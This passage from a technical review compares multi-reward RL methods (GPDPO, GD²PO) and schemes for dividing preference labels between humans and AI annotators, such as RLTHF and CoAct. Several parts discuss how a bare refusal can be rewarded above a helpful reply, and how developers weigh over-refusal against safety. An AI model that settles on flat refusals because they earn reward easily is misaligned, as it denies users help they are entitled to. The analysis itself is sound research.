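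GPDPO recovers some of this information by comparing rollouts with one another instead of with the group's average. It finds pairs in which one rollout is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Nearly 90% of the dropped rollouts belonged to at least one such pair. GPDPO keeps GD²PO's filter for the main update and adds a DPO-like loss that makes the better rollout of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This requires no extra rollouts or scoring.

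In the example where the filter drops A, GPDPO would keep it, because A beats C on both objectives. But B, the bare refusal, also beats C on both, so GPDPO would make B more likely too. It can't compare A with B, which is the comparison the developer cares about most.

The researchers trained two small Qwen models with four rollouts per prompt. The table shows the percentage of 597 tool-use questions that each model got right.

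| Model | Rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Two | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Two | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Three | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Three | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO did best every time, but it beat GD²PO by 5 to 15 questions, with a single run of each method. An ablation makes the explanation more convincing, because extra comparisons alone weren't enough to beat GD²PO. When the researchers ordered the pairs by total reward instead of requiring the rewards to agree, the smaller model's accuracy with two rewards fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, below GD²PO's.

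It's unclear how far this carries over to helpfulness and harmlessness. The rewards here were for correct tool calls, long enough reasoning and, in some runs, the right format. One response can easily satisfy all of them, and most of the trained models earned nearly the maximum length reward. Conflicts between these rewards should fade as the model improves. In the GD²PO experiments, by contrast, conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training.

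### Whether conflicting prompts deserve more rollouts

Neither paper shows that a developer should generate more rollouts for conflicting prompts. The GD²PO experiment doubled the number for every prompt, and GPDPO always used four.

Other researchers divide rollouts unevenly among prompts, but they use different signals. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) moves rollouts towards prompts whose rollouts have all received the same reward. In its example, four questions share 16 rollouts. Two of them have produced mixed results after two rollouts each, so the method gives the remaining 12 to the other two. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers how much a prompt's rewards vary, which depends on its difficulty. *CERO* (2026) also decides when in training to use the budget, and *Dataset Mismatch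 Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) favours the prompts that most affect how training samples prompts. No study seems to have allocated rollouts by the conflict between two rewards.

Sampling more rollouts on conflicting prompts could plausibly help. If the policy writes a reply that is both safe and useful 5% of the time, four rollouts will include at least one such reply only 19% of the time, whereas 32 rollouts will include one 81% of the time. That reply is likely to have a positive advantage on both objectives, so training can reinforce it. But if the policy never writes such a reply, the 28 extra rollouts are wasted, and a high conflict score doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

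A developer could therefore generate four rollouts for every prompt and generate more only for prompts where all four conflict, stopping when a good reply appears or the prompt has 32 rollouts. As with resampling for preference pairs, prompts that still have no good reply could go to a person. To test whether conflict is the right trigger, the developer would compare this with a run that gives the same number of extra rollouts to random prompts, and another that gives them to prompts with identical rewards.

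### Dividing labels between people and AI annotators

AI annotators are much cheaper than people, so it makes sense to have the AI label everything and people check a small part. The difficulty is finding the labels the AI got wrong.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for labels that don't fit the general pattern. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the results. If most labels are right, the reward model learns the common pattern and gives a small or negative score gap to pairs whose labels don't follow it. People relabel some of those pairs, the reward model is retrained, and the process repeats.

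On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% of the pairs. Labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $600 for people and less than $100 for GPT-4o, compared with $10,000 for people alone. A policy trained on the resulting labels beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when people labelled everything and 52.5% when people labelled a random 6%.

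Roughly one label in ten was still wrong, and the true error rate may be higher. Min and colleagues' reviewers judged 13 of 100 random labels in the helpfulness part of this dataset to be wrong. A perfect reward model would match labels like those only about 87% of the time, so the labels in the RLTHF test may have been cleaner than the originals.

Routing also explains only part of the gain. RLTHF repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful AI labels. After five rounds, accuracy was 87.7% with those two steps and 75.8% without them.

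One of RLTHF's shortcuts looks dangerous for a dataset with two objectives. When a pair's score gap is very negative, RLTHF treats the AI's label as wrong and reverses it without human review. If a dataset contains only a few harmlessness pairs, the reward model could score the more harmful responses much higher, as Anthropic's helpfulness-only model did, and RLTHF would reverse the correct labels. A developer should have people check any reversal that affects safety.

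*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own consistency instead. The policy answers each question eight times, and the most common answer becomes the preferred response while the least common becomes the rejected one. If the answers vary a lot, an oracle checks the pair. Because a policy can repeat the same mistake in all eight answers, the oracle also checks some pairs with consistent answers when the question is unlike those the policy has already answered correctly. In the last round, more than 80% of the consistent answers CoAct flagged were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the researchers picked the least consistent answers from the same group.

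After four rounds of 300 oracle labels, CoAct had raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary school maths problems, from 23.5% to 43.6%. Training on randomly chosen labels raised it to 34.6%, and the best rival selection rule raised it to 39.4%. The rivals trained only on the oracle's labels, but CoAct also trained on pairs that the policy had labelled itself. Limited to the oracle's labels, CoAct scored 36.4%, below the best rival, so its overall advantage came from the additional AI-labelled data rather than from choosing better pairs for the oracle.

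The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, although the paper describes the method as collaboration between humans and AI. All the tasks were mathematics and science questions with definite answers. Consistency could be misleading for a risky request. A policy that gives out the senator's address eight times out of eight is very consistent, so CoAct might well accept its label without checking it.

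### Whether conflict finds the labels that need a person

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tries to separate an AI annotator's ignorance of what people think from disagreement among those people.

Suppose an AI judge predicts that people will split evenly on each of two pairs of responses, and the developer gives each prediction the same weight as five human labels. One pair has no human labels yet, and the other has ten, also evenly split. One more vote for the first response moves the estimate from 50% to 58% on the unlabelled pair, but only from 50% to 53% on the labelled pair. A routing rule based on the predicted split would treat the two pairs as equally urgent.

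Lail tested the idea on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Sending people the 10% of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well. The judge's own confidence didn't help, because it averaged over 90 out of 100 even though the judge's predictions were about three times as far off as sampling noise would explain.

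None of these methods uses conflict between objectives to decide what people review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does not either. It uses signs of uncertainty to decide which content moderation decisions to send to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer, because it records how controversial each pair is and gives this information to the AI annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples, to help them judge the pair. Liu and colleagues' SHF-CAS selects responses for review based on conflict, but the conflict is between the policy and a reward model for a single objective.

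Conflict alone would probably be a poor routing signal because it is too common. Sending every conflicting pair in BeaverTails to human reviewers would mean reviewing over half the dataset, compared with the 6% that RLTHF needed. Many of those reviews would be unnecessary. For example, if one reply gives a senator's home address and the other declines, an AI annotator can easily tell that the first is more helpful and the second is safer, so a person doesn't need to judge either question.

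Conflict might still be useful in combination with the AI's uncertainty. A developer could check this on PKU-SafeRLHF by having an AI annotator label each pair for both objectives, then comparing its errors on conflicting and non-conflicting pairs where it seemed equally sure. If it made more mistakes on the conflicting pairs, conflict would help find errors that uncertainty misses.

### What developers have disclosed

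Developers have published little about how they handle these conflicts. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documentation up to September 2025 for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found that developers rarely state which objective takes priority, and that the most detailed accounts are the oldest.

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI told the people labelling its training data to put helpfulness first, but told the final evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same pair of responses could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta told annotators who wrote example responses to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on prompts that might lead to problematic responses. Meta collected preference labels for helpfulness and safety separately, about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

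Meta's 2024 work on Llama 3 comes closest to sending more data to conflicting prompts. Meta varied the ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples to find the best compromise between refusing too often and breaking its safety rules. Helpfulness and harmlessness are presumably hardest to reconcile in borderline examples, so choosing their share of the data targets conflict by category. This approach doesn't require a score for each prompt, and a developer can judge each mix by how the trained model behaves. Google said something similar about Gemma 2, in less detail: it chose the data mix to improve helpfulness while minimising harm.

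Chalkidis found no stated priorities in the documentation for the main 2025 releases, including GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. OpenAI's Model Spec does give some rules more authority than others, but a developer could pursue the behaviour it describes with very different mixes of data and amounts of human review.

A priority rule can also be hard to apply during training. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to optimize for the easy one almost regardless of how the two are weighted. They had more success when they counted the easy reward only once the hard one had passed a threshold. Their experiments rewarded correct answers to maths problems and short responses.

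Harmlessness is usually the easier reward for an assistant to earn, because a flat refusal is enough. A developer who wanted to follow Llama 2's priority would have to reverse the arrangement and count helpfulness only in replies that are safe enough. A reply giving the senator's address would then earn nothing for being helpful, while the advice on empathy and communication would earn more than a bare refusal. If GD²PO's filter is on, however, it could still remove some of those useful replies from training for being slightly less safe than the group's average.
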